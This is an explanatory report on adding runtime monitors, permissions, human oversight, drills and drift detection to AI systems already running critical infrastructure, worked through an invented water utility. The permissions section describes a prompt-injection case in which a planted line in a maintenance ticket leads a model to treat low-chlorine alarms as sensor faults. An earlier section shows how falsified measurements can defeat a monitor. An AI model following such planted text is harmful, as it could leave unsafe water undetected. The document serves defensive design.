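Suppose the monitor wrongly takes over after 0.5% of model B's decisions and sounds an alarm each time. With 288 decisions a day, this causes 1.4 false alarms daily, or about 526 a year. If real danger arises once in 50 years, staff will see roughly 26,000 false alarms for every real one. They may well start ignoring the alarms, or restoring model B each time without checking, and someone may eventually disconnect the monitor to stop the interruptions.

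To get down to one false alarm a month, the utility would need an error rate of about 0.01%. It could require two bad readings in a row before switching. If the errors were independent, the chance of two together would be 0.005 × 0.005, or one false alarm every 139 days. But they may not be independent, because an air bubble in the sensor can easily last more than five minutes.

Waiting for the second reading also adds five minutes to the response. The chlorine could then rise by 0.75 mg/L instead of 0.5, so the switch point would have to fall to 3.25 mg/L. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile networks, makes the same general point that tuning a monitor to give fewer false alarms uses up the margin that covers its delay. If the plant often runs at 3.3 mg/L in summer, the lower switch point might cause more interruptions than the second reading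 prevents.

A graded response can make this less painful. *Assured autonomy* (2025) suggests tightening the permitted actions when the system crosses a threshold, switching to a conservative policy if the problem persists, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. For example, the utility could limit increases in the dose at 3.2 mg/L and switch controllers at 3.5 mg/L. It should use tests on its own data to set the false alarm rate. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns, a threshold chosen this way provides evidence about how the system behaves but not a formal guarantee.

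### A monitor that fails with the model

Suppose the monitor and model B both read the same chlorine sensor, and it sticks at 1.0 mg/L when the real level is 1.5, model B's target. The model keeps raising the dose, and the monitor does nothing because its reading stays at 1.0. At the fastest rate, the chlorine level passes 4.0 mg/L in 50 minutes without an alarm, because the switching rule, though correct, is applied to a false reading.

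*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that shared sensing, model or timing failures can defeat both the check and the fallback. If the monitor runs on model B's server and the server freezes, the utility loses both the monitor and the model. The trusted controller also needs its own source of information, since a wrong flow reading would make it set the wrong dose.

The obvious remedy is a second sensor, preferably of a different type, with its own power supply and water sample. The utility can also do a rough check without a chlorine sensor. If the pump adds 30 grams of chlorine a minute to water flowing at 10,000 litres a minute, the result should be about 3 mg/L, less whatever the water consumes. If the sensor read 1.0 mg/L, the utility would need to find out why.

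When two sensors disagree, a monitor can't identify which one is wrong, but with three it can use the majority reading even if one is bad. A monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors of the same kind to withstand q false ones. Al-Eryani proves a more general result for attackers who falsify measurements. If measurement noise is zero, the monitor can keep its guarantee only if removing any 2q measurements would still leave enough to determine whether the system is safe. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical, and no detector can tell them apart.

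A monitor can tolerate many more corrupted measurements if some sensors are protected. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile network, placing three measurements beyond the attacker's reach raised the limit from two to six. The utility could connect one chlorine sensor directly to the monitor and keep it off the plant network. Encrypting the existing sensor's signal wouldn't provide the same protection, because encryption doesn't correct a wrong reading.

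An inspector can check the arrangement in an afternoon. The utility should be able to produce the calculation behind the switch point, a wiring diagram, and a log of every takeover and change to the limits. The inspector can then have staff feed the monitor a test reading of 3.6, see whether the trusted controller takes over, and ask which parts the monitor shares with model B.

### What tests on simulated grids found

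*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested runtime assurance on a simulated version of the power grid in north-eastern North America, with 48 generators. An AI controller proposed new power outputs ten times a second. A fast check rejected any proposal that would overload a line. A second check predicted the grid's frequency one second ahead and rejected any proposal that would push it down to 59.4 hertz, where utilities start disconnecting customers, or change it too quickly. After any rejection, a conventional controller took over.

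In the simulated grid, wind turbines replaced 14 large generators. This reduced the grid's inertia, which is the resistance of heavy spinning machines to sudden changes in frequency. With the lower inertia, the checks rejected about 1% of the proposals. When Shamseldein restored the original inertia, they rejected 99.9%. The training data had included inertia values both above and below the original, so checking whether each input was within its training range would not have predicted the increase.

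The fallback worked, but by then the AI was contributing almost nothing. An operator who watched only the frequency might not have noticed. Utilities should therefore track how often the fallback takes over, since a sudden increase can be a sign that the model no longer suits the plant.

The test can't show that the checks would prevent a blackout. The simulator itself kept supply and demand in balance, which held the frequency near 60 hertz under every controller. The frequency check also treated the whole grid as one machine, so it couldn't detect one region's generators swinging against another's. Shamseldein left delayed and corrupted measurements for later work, although such faults can mislead a monitor.

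Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, found a more mixed result on a small simulated grid. After a power line failed, an AI controller alone lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps. With a check that simulated each action and vetoed unsafe ones, it lasted 158, but the check intervened about 24 times per run and the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit. A redesigned controller that chose among broader strategies, with the same kind of check, lasted all 200 steps and needed a veto only once every four runs.

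The vetoes probably couldn't prevent the overloads because, after the line failed, doing nothing was also dangerous. A veto is useful only if something safer can replace the blocked action. Malik's figures are only a rough indication, since they come from 20 simulated runs and the manuscript gives two different values for the check's loading limit. The logic of runtime assurance is persuasive, but neither study shows how well it works when engineers add it to an old plant with worn sensors and incomplete drawings.

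### Permissions for language models and agents

A switch point suits a model that outputs a number, but model C outputs text, so the utility has to limit what that text can cause. The most dependable way is to restrict the account the model uses to reach other systems. If the account can read alarms but can't change settings, model C can't open a valve, however it is prompted.

This matters because an attacker can redirect a language model by planting instructions in text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The model receives its own instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose somebody adds a line to a maintenance ticket telling Model C to treat low-chlorine alarms as sensor faults. If Model C reads the ticket while looking for the cause of an alarm, it may follow the line as though the utility had written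 it.

Suppliers can train a model to resist such text, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect training and careful instructions to remain imperfect because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects. A second AI can review the first one's proposed actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes such a gate for changes that AI agents make to cloud systems. The gate can enforce its procedure strictly but may still misjudge what a change means, so it is useful alongside narrow permissions but would replace them poorly.

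Even with read-only access, Model C could give an operator bad advice, and if it can also send messages or open web pages, it could leak the plant's drawings. The utility should give the model access only to the documents and connections it needs.

Agents need more limits because they are supposed to act. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a design for reducing water losses in Jordan. It gives the agent a short list of functions, such as closing a valve or changing a pump's speed. Each function checks the requested values and logs the action, and critical functions need an operator's approval. The design starts with monitoring and alerts, then adds recommendations, and allows autonomous control only in the last phase. An operator retrofitting an agent that already acts can move it back to making recommendations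 until the checks are in place.

Permissions that cover one action at a time can allow dangerous combinations. Closing either of two valves might be harmless, while closing both cuts off a hospital. The check therefore has to take into account the state of the network as well as the latest request. Whoever approves an action should see the exact command and the equipment it affects, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. An inspector can test the permissions by asking staff to log in with the agent's account and attempt a forbidden action.

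### What the joint guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT, partly because the models can fabricate plausible information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

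The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that an outside AI system has no permanent route in. They want operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, and to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. Operators should also ask suppliers whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and insist on the ability to turn off its AI features. Suppliers should tell their customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice.

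Much of this is straightforward for model C. Model B is harder because nobody can usefully approve 288 doses a day. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to create points where a person steps in. The utility could let model B set routine doses and require approval only for unusual ones. The trusted controller would run the plant until somebody responds.

The guidance is voluntary, and most of it is for operators who haven't installed the AI yet. The agencies advise operators to assess whether they need AI, test it on separate equipment and negotiate the contract. An operator three years into a contract has less bargaining power and may have to wait until renewal to demand an off switch. The agencies also leave the operator to choose the thresholds, calculate the switch points and work out how to add a monitor to a plant that can't stop.

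A sensible way to add a monitor is to run it at first without control of the pumps, recording when it would have taken over. In a few weeks, the utility could measure the false alarm rate at its own plant, though those weeks may not include a storm. Staff can then practise the handover at a quiet hour before they connect the monitor to the controls. Meanwhile, engineers can test the new limits against the two unsafe doses that operators corrected in the past. If the limits would have missed either one, the earlier 90% estimate is probably too high, and the utility should reconsider the rebuild.

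## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

Most of the protections described so far ultimately depend on a person. The simple controller at the invented water utility runs the chlorine dosing only until staff take charge, and model C's advice on alarms is safe only if an operator can recognise bad advice. Human checks are popular in retrofits because they're easy to add. A manager can add an approval step in an afternoon without changing the supplier's code.

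Human review of an AI's output helps only if the reviewer has time to act, information that doesn't come from the model, authority to overrule it, and recent practice at the job. Authority is the easiest of these to grant formally. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, an early AI tool in a power-grid control room, which offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the operators in full control. But if a manager demands a written explanation whenever staff reject a plan and none when they accept one, staff will learn to accept the tool's plans.

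Operators can fail by trusting the AI too much while it runs, or by losing the skill they need when it stops. The utility has to test for both, because a highly skilled operator may still approve a bad dose without checking it, and a sceptical one may have forgotten how to set the dose by hand.

### Trusting the model too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.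 For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average.

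The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Few operators would keep a model that was wrong half the time. Rarer errors do less damage overall, but an operator who has seen 200 good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully.

Other experiments had less worrying results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice for 560 of the estimates. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold 67 times, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. Legal reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes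 and gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

People can also trust a model too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Simply telling staff to be suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse.

Changes to the interface may work better than warnings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Experienced doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But even the doctors deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely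 to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

The utility could have operators choose the likely cause of a serious alarm before model C's advice appears, and make rejecting the advice as quick as accepting it. Choosing a cause first would be far too slow for every alarm, so operators should do it only when a mistake could hurt someone. The students' results also suggest that the two failures are connected, because an operator who loses the skill to do the job may lose the ability to spot the model's mistakes too.

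### A human check added to two million cars

Tesla has tried to strengthen human supervision of a system already in use. Its Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

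The remedy was a software update. According to the filing, which Teslarati quotes, it would make visual alerts more prominent and automatic steering easier to turn on and off. It would also add checks when drivers turned on automatic steering or used it away from motorways, and eventually suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

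That figure measures how many cars got the update, not whether drivers paid more attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes. When the regulator tested cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. ABC17 News reports that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

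The unchanged warnings and the reversible setting are better reasons to doubt the update than the 20 crashes, which alone don't show that it failed. The update may have prevented other crashes, and to judge its effect NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion as of December 2026.

The invented utility could make the same mistake with model B. If the utility requires staff to approve unusual chlorine doses, it should measure how many bad doses they catch, and it shouldn't let an operator turn off the approval step because it's annoying.

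### Losing the skill to work without it

Skill loss, often called deskilling, is harder to notice because the AI compensates for it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

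Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, so the tool looked helpful compared with the doctors' unaided work at the time, but not compared with their work before they had it.

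The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't rule out that they were rushing. The centres with the highest initial rates also fell the most, as might happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

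*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of skill loss. A later trial didn't reproduce the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

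| Examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The results for the experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss.

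Timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian team measured performance for months after taking the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that withdraws a tool permanently, but less so for an operator whose AI stops unexpectedly, because the staff have to perform well in the first hour.

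The doctors in both studies also kept examining patients themselves while the AI pointed things out. At the invented utility, Model B took over dosing, and the operators have rarely set a dose in three years. They have probably lost more skill than the doctors did, though neither study can show how much.

### Restoring Ukraine's grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to American investigators. The attackers also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't simply close the breakers again from the control room.

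Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of the network manually for months. AI had no role in the attack, but the recovery is good evidence that manual operation can work under severe stress. The recovery depended on breakers that still had manual controls and on having enough staff who knew where to go and what to do.

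A water utility might find manual operation harder to sustain than a power utility would. A breaker stays closed once someone has closed it, so the crew can move on to the next substation. Someone dosing chlorine by hand has to keep adjusting the dose as the flow changes, for as long as the AI is off. The number of staff who can start manual operation is therefore a poor guide to how long they can sustain it.

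### Setting the minimum staff and skills

The utility should plan for losing all three models at once, as could happen in a cloud outage. Suppose that setting the chlorine by hand every half hour takes 20 minutes of work an hour, setting the pumps takes 15, and sorting alarms unaided takes 40. That adds up to 75 minutes of work an hour, which is more than the single night-shift operator can do, however well trained.

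The utility needs a second person, who could be on call but would have to live close enough to arrive well within the 55 minutes that staff have to spare. For a long outage, the utility also needs enough people to fill both posts around the clock. A week has 168 hours, and an operator might work 35 of them after leave and training, so each post takes about five people.

The skills should be specific enough to test. For example, each person expected to take over should be able to take a chlorine sample, calculate a dose from the flow, put the pump into manual control and recognise a stuck sensor. "Familiar with manual operation" is too vague to test. Nobody knows how fast these skills fade at a particular plant, so the utility could start with practice every three months and shorten the gap if people get slower between sessions.

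### Timing the drills

A drill with the AI off should start the clock when the fault begins. If the organiser announces that model B has failed, the drill leaves out the time staff need to notice, which may be the slowest part. The invented utility's first drill, on a simulator connected to a copy of the control screens, went badly:

| Minutes | Earlier estimate | First drill | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
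| Notice the bad dose | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Find the cause | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Take over and correct it | 15 | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 130 | 70 |
| Left before water reaches a customer | 55 | −10 | 50 |

The operator knew how to set the dose. But the password for the manual panel had expired and the only printed procedure was in a locked office, and more training wouldn't have fixed either problem.

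The utility should compare the slowest realistic result with the two hours available, because an average can hide a shift that would fail. By the same 95% test as for model B's clean record, even 20 successful drills in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven, so the utility shouldn't claim too much from success. At least one drill a year should continue through a shift change, because an outage can outlast a shift, as Amazon's did in 2025 when it lasted about 15 hours.

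Testing for over-trust needs another kind of exercise. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes having an AI make deliberate errors, then checking whether operators catch them by comparing its conclusions with other data. Its example is an imagined military command post, so the paper offers no evidence that the drills reduce over-reliance. The invented utility could try a drill on a training copy of model C, since putting false advice into the live control room would be reckless. The utility would mix bad advice with good, then count how often staff accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

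Simulators are useful for both kinds of exercise. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave four groups of 23 people different levels of support, including AI for one group. Most were junior engineers drawn from master's students. An operator could use a similar design with its own night shift and withdraw the AI halfway through.

Each drill's log should include the participants' names, the time of each step, the doses they set, every fault they found and the date it was fixed. An inspector can test the log by picking a name from that night's rota and asking that person to set a dose on the simulator.

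### What drills cost

Managers may reasonably object that drills, especially live ones, take scarce staff away from their work and could cause the accident they are meant to prevent. Suppose the utility runs 12 drills a year for a total of $10,000, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $20 million accident. That adds $24,000 a year in expected losses. Suppose also that staff have to take over for real once every two years, and that practice cuts their chance of causing such an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Practice then prevents $80,000 a year in expected losses, which is more than the $34,000 the drills cost in spending and added risk. But if each drill had more than about a 1-in-3,400 chance of causing an accident, the drills would cost more than they save.

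The utility can reduce that risk by starting on the simulator. Staff can then calculate doses at the plant while model B keeps control, and compare their answers with the model's. They should take over the real pump only at a quiet hour, with the automatic limits active, an experienced colleague watching, and an agreed chlorine level at which the drill stops. These sessions would also start to give the utility the baseline it never had.

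If the managers still consider a supervised drill on a quiet afternoon too dangerous, they can't count on manual dosing during a storm at night. They would need another fallback, or a much stronger case for relying on the model.

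## Detecting drift and updating a model that others depend on

Drills prepare staff for a model that stops working, but a model can also keep running while its output gets worse, even if nobody has changed its code. Engineers call the cause drift, which is a change over time in the model's inputs or in the world it models.

A model's inputs can change, or the right output for the same inputs can change, and a test for one change can miss the other. Model B, which sets the chlorine dose at the hypothetical water utility, might start to receive readings from warmer river water than its training data covered. Or its readings could look the same while ammonia from a new farm upstream enters the river. Ammonia uses up chlorine, so the dose that used to suit those readings would now be too low.

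Operators can't count on a regulator to notice drift. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of harmful events involving medical devices, but according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy isn't reportable. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices does discuss plans for detecting drift after a device is in use.

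### How to notice drift

An input-distribution test compares recent readings with those from a reference period, such as the model's first year, and can detect changes that a check on single readings would miss. For example, every river temperature in March might be within the normal range, but far more than usual might be near the top of it. One common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the two periods in the percentage of readings below any given value. If 30% of readings were below 8°C in the reference March and only 10% are this March, the gap is at least 20 percentage points.

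With enough data, the test also flags differences that don't matter. Model B takes about 8,640 readings a month, so when two months are compared at the usual 5% level, a gap of two percentage points counts as statistically significant. Readings five minutes apart are also nearly identical, which the test doesn't allow for. The utility would do better to check its logs for how large the gap was when doses were bad. It should also keep the same reference year, because comparing each month with the one before can miss a slow decline.

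None of this would detect the ammonia if the plant doesn't measure it. To catch a change like that, the utility has to compare the model's output with what happened afterwards. It can check model A's demand forecast against the meters the next day, and model B's doses against laboratory samples within hours. A model that predicts when pumps will wear out might take years to check. The longer the wait for outcomes, the more the operator has to rely on input tests.

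Model C, which advises on alarms, needs a different check because it produces text. The utility could give it the same 100 old alarms every week and have an engineer review any answers that change in substance. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the supplier had altered the model. Old alarms can't reveal changes in the plant itself, so the engineer should add some recent ones.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small errors that persist. Suppose the daily laboratory average for chlorine normally varies around model B's target of 1.5 mg/L with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each day, an engineer updates a running total:

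new total = old total + today's shortfall − 0.05 (or zero, if the result is negative)

The 0.05 is half the drift that the utility wants to catch, and it stops ordinary variation from building up. If chlorine settles 0.1 mg/L below target, the total rises by an average of 0.05 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 0.4 in about eight days. The table compares three limits with a simpler rule that looks at one day at a time:

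| Alarm rule | Average days to detect the drift | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 0.3 | 6 | 120 |
| Running total reaches 0.4 | 8 | 340 |
| Running total reaches 0.5 | 10 | 930 |
| One day is 0.3 below target | 44 | 740 |

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 delays detection by four days but cuts false alarms from three a year to one every two and a half years. This is worthwhile here because a shortfall of 0.1 mg/L does little harm in four days and the automatic limits deal with sudden jumps. The one-day rule is much slower and gives no fewer false alarms than the highest limit. These figures assume that each day's error is independent. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so the utility should test the limits on its own records.

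An alarm should start an investigation, beginning with the sensor. A dirty sensor's readings can look like drift, and a model that retrains itself on them will learn the error. If the sensors are fine, the utility can tighten model B's limits for now and ask the supplier for a new version.

### Why a more accurate model can be less safe

Suppose the supplier sends one, and engineers replay 10,000 past cases through both versions. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one gets 300 wrong, so the update cuts errors by 40%. But the old version had got 180 of those 300 right. Each of the 180 is a negative flip, a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that change in this way:

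negative flip rate = 180 ÷ 10,000 = 1.8%

Both versions get the other 120 wrong. The update therefore fixed 380 cases and broke 180, and average accuracy shows only the net gain of 200.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on where the 180 are. Suppose that 400 of the replayed cases come from storms, and that 150 of the flips are among them:

| | Cases | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
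|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 9,600 | 480 (5%) | 140 (1.5%) |
| Storms | 400 | 20 (5%) | 160 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) |

The update makes the water less safe overall if an error during a storm does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Storm errors may well be that harmful, because storms wash dirt and germs into the river. If the flips had been spread evenly, only about 7 would have come from storms. The error rate in storms would then have fallen slightly, to about 4%, and the utility would have had little reason to hesitate over the update.

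Knowing where the errors occur also suggests a better option than using either version alone. If the utility had used the new version in ordinary conditions and the old one in storms, it would have made only 160 errors on these cases. To do this, it would have to maintain both versions and recognise storms reliably. It should also test this combination on new cases, because it chose the split after seeing the results.

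Flips can do extra damage when people have learned the old model's weaknesses. Suppose operators catch 90% of errors in situations where they know model B is unreliable, but only 10% where they have come to trust it. They miss 50 of the old version's 500 errors. With the new version, they miss 12 of the 120 familiar errors and 162 of the 180 new ones, for a total of 174. That is more than three times as many as before, even though the new version makes fewer errors. The operators would adapt eventually, but until then the missed errors could affect customers' drinking water.

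Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI adviser affects the people using it in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants worked with an adviser for 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers replaced it with a version that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. Teams did better if the new version was compatible with what people had learned about the old one. If it made errors in new places, they did worse until performance settled again, even though the advice was more accurate. The researchers also found that training a model on more data could make it more accurate but surprisingly incompatible with the earlier version.

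### Reducing negative flips

Developers have mostly tried to reduce flips during training. They can use distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one, or combine several models into an ensemble, which takes more computing power to run. Xie and colleagues (2021) treated this as constrained optimisation, improving the model while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. In practice they relaxed that limit into a distillation penalty, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

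All these methods have trade-offs. A model that imitates its predecessor too closely can inherit its mistakes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that must learn new categories. If an old category scores only slightly higher than the others, a small change to the model can flip the answer, so the method protects that margin. But this can make the model worse at recognising the new categories, which are often the reason for the update.

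How common flips are in language models is clearer from Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared six pairs of old and new models on six tests. Some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice, many subjects | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
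| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Multiple choice, many subjects | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |

These rates look worse than the 1.8% for model B partly because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right. As a share of all 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen's rate is about 12%. The models were also small, dated from 2023 to 2025, and answered without extended reasoning. They got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that almost any change would lose. Qwen lost far fewer correct answers in school mathematics, which the old version had nearly mastered. A current model doing a job it is good at would probably flip less often too, but an operator would have to count the flips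 to know.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that could identify a flip as it happens. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best guide. Among cases the old model had got right, it separated flips from the rest with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But the operators of a working system don't know which cases those are, and on the full set of questions the AUC fell to about 0.6, not much better than chance. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text helped more often.

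They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it repaired some flips but accuracy didn't rise, because the old model got wrong other cases that the new one would have got right. The best result came from a programming test with only 17 flips, and the researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the data. The method also needs the models' internal probabilities, which the supplier of a hosted model such as model C may not provide.

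*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* takes a more cautious approach to one kind of change, letting a model that reads text and images decline to answer. It sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on separate test images. The answering model stays the same, so a case it used to get right can become a refusal but not a wrong answer, and a refusal is much safer when the model is advising on alarms.

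Changing one fact in a language model can disturb related ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures this by rechecking facts up to five links away from the one that changed, and uses 50 unrelated questions to detect general damage. If the utility updates model C's information about one pump, it should also test the model on the valves and tanks connected to that pump. An updated model can also become vulnerable to attack on inputs that the old version handled safely, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes, so the tests should include some hostile inputs.

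### Releasing an update in stages

The invented utility can't retrain model B, but it can decide when to accept a new version and how much to trust it. It should lock the version in use by turning off automatic updates and recording the model's hash and settings. When it does update, it should keep the old version ready to run in case it has to switch back.

Engineers then replay past cases, including storms, near misses and faulty sensors, through both versions. Somebody who knows the plant should review each negative flip. The utility should decide beforehand which flips it will not accept, such as any that would send unsafe water to customers during a storm.

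The next step is to run the new version in shadow, where it receives live readings and calculates doses while the old version controls the pump. Engineers can save time by examining only the cases where the two disagree. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, these would be the 560 that changed between right and wrong, plus up to 120 that both versions got wrong in different ways. But shadow running can't show how the plant will respond to the new version's doses, because only the old version's doses reach the water.

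Only a live trial can show that, and it should start small. A company with twenty plants could begin with one or two. The invented utility has a single plant, so it could start by using the new version on calm weekdays, when a full shift is present, and add nights and storms later. It could also ask the supplier which other plants already run the new version and what went wrong there.

The utility should write the rules for stopping the trial before it begins, because people who have spent months on an update will find reasons to carry on. For example, the utility might return to the old version if the simple controller takes over twice in one day, or if any tap sample falls outside 0.5 to 2 mg/L. The operator on duty should be able to apply the rules without asking anyone.

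If the trial goes well, the utility can gradually let the new version run in more conditions. By the same 95% test used for model B's clean record, a fortnight without a failure rules out only a failure rate above about one every five days. If there was no storm in that fortnight, the trial hasn't tested the new version in storms at all. The utility should therefore decide when to end each stage based on the conditions the new version has run in as well as the time elapsed.

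An inspector should ask for the drift charts with their alarm limits and for the file on the latest update, which should contain the list of flips, the shadow results and stop rules dated before the release. The inspector can also have an engineer compute the running model's hash and compare it with the approved version's.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file of detection rules that crashed Windows machines around the world. The file was configuration data and had nothing to do with CrowdStrike's AI models, but the crash shows what can happen when a supplier updates everyone at once.

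CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that could refer to 21 inputs, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier set of rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The company's tests used the same setting. When one of the new rules required a specific value, the software tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. A program meant to catch faulty files had approved the file containing that rule because the program was also written for 21 inputs.

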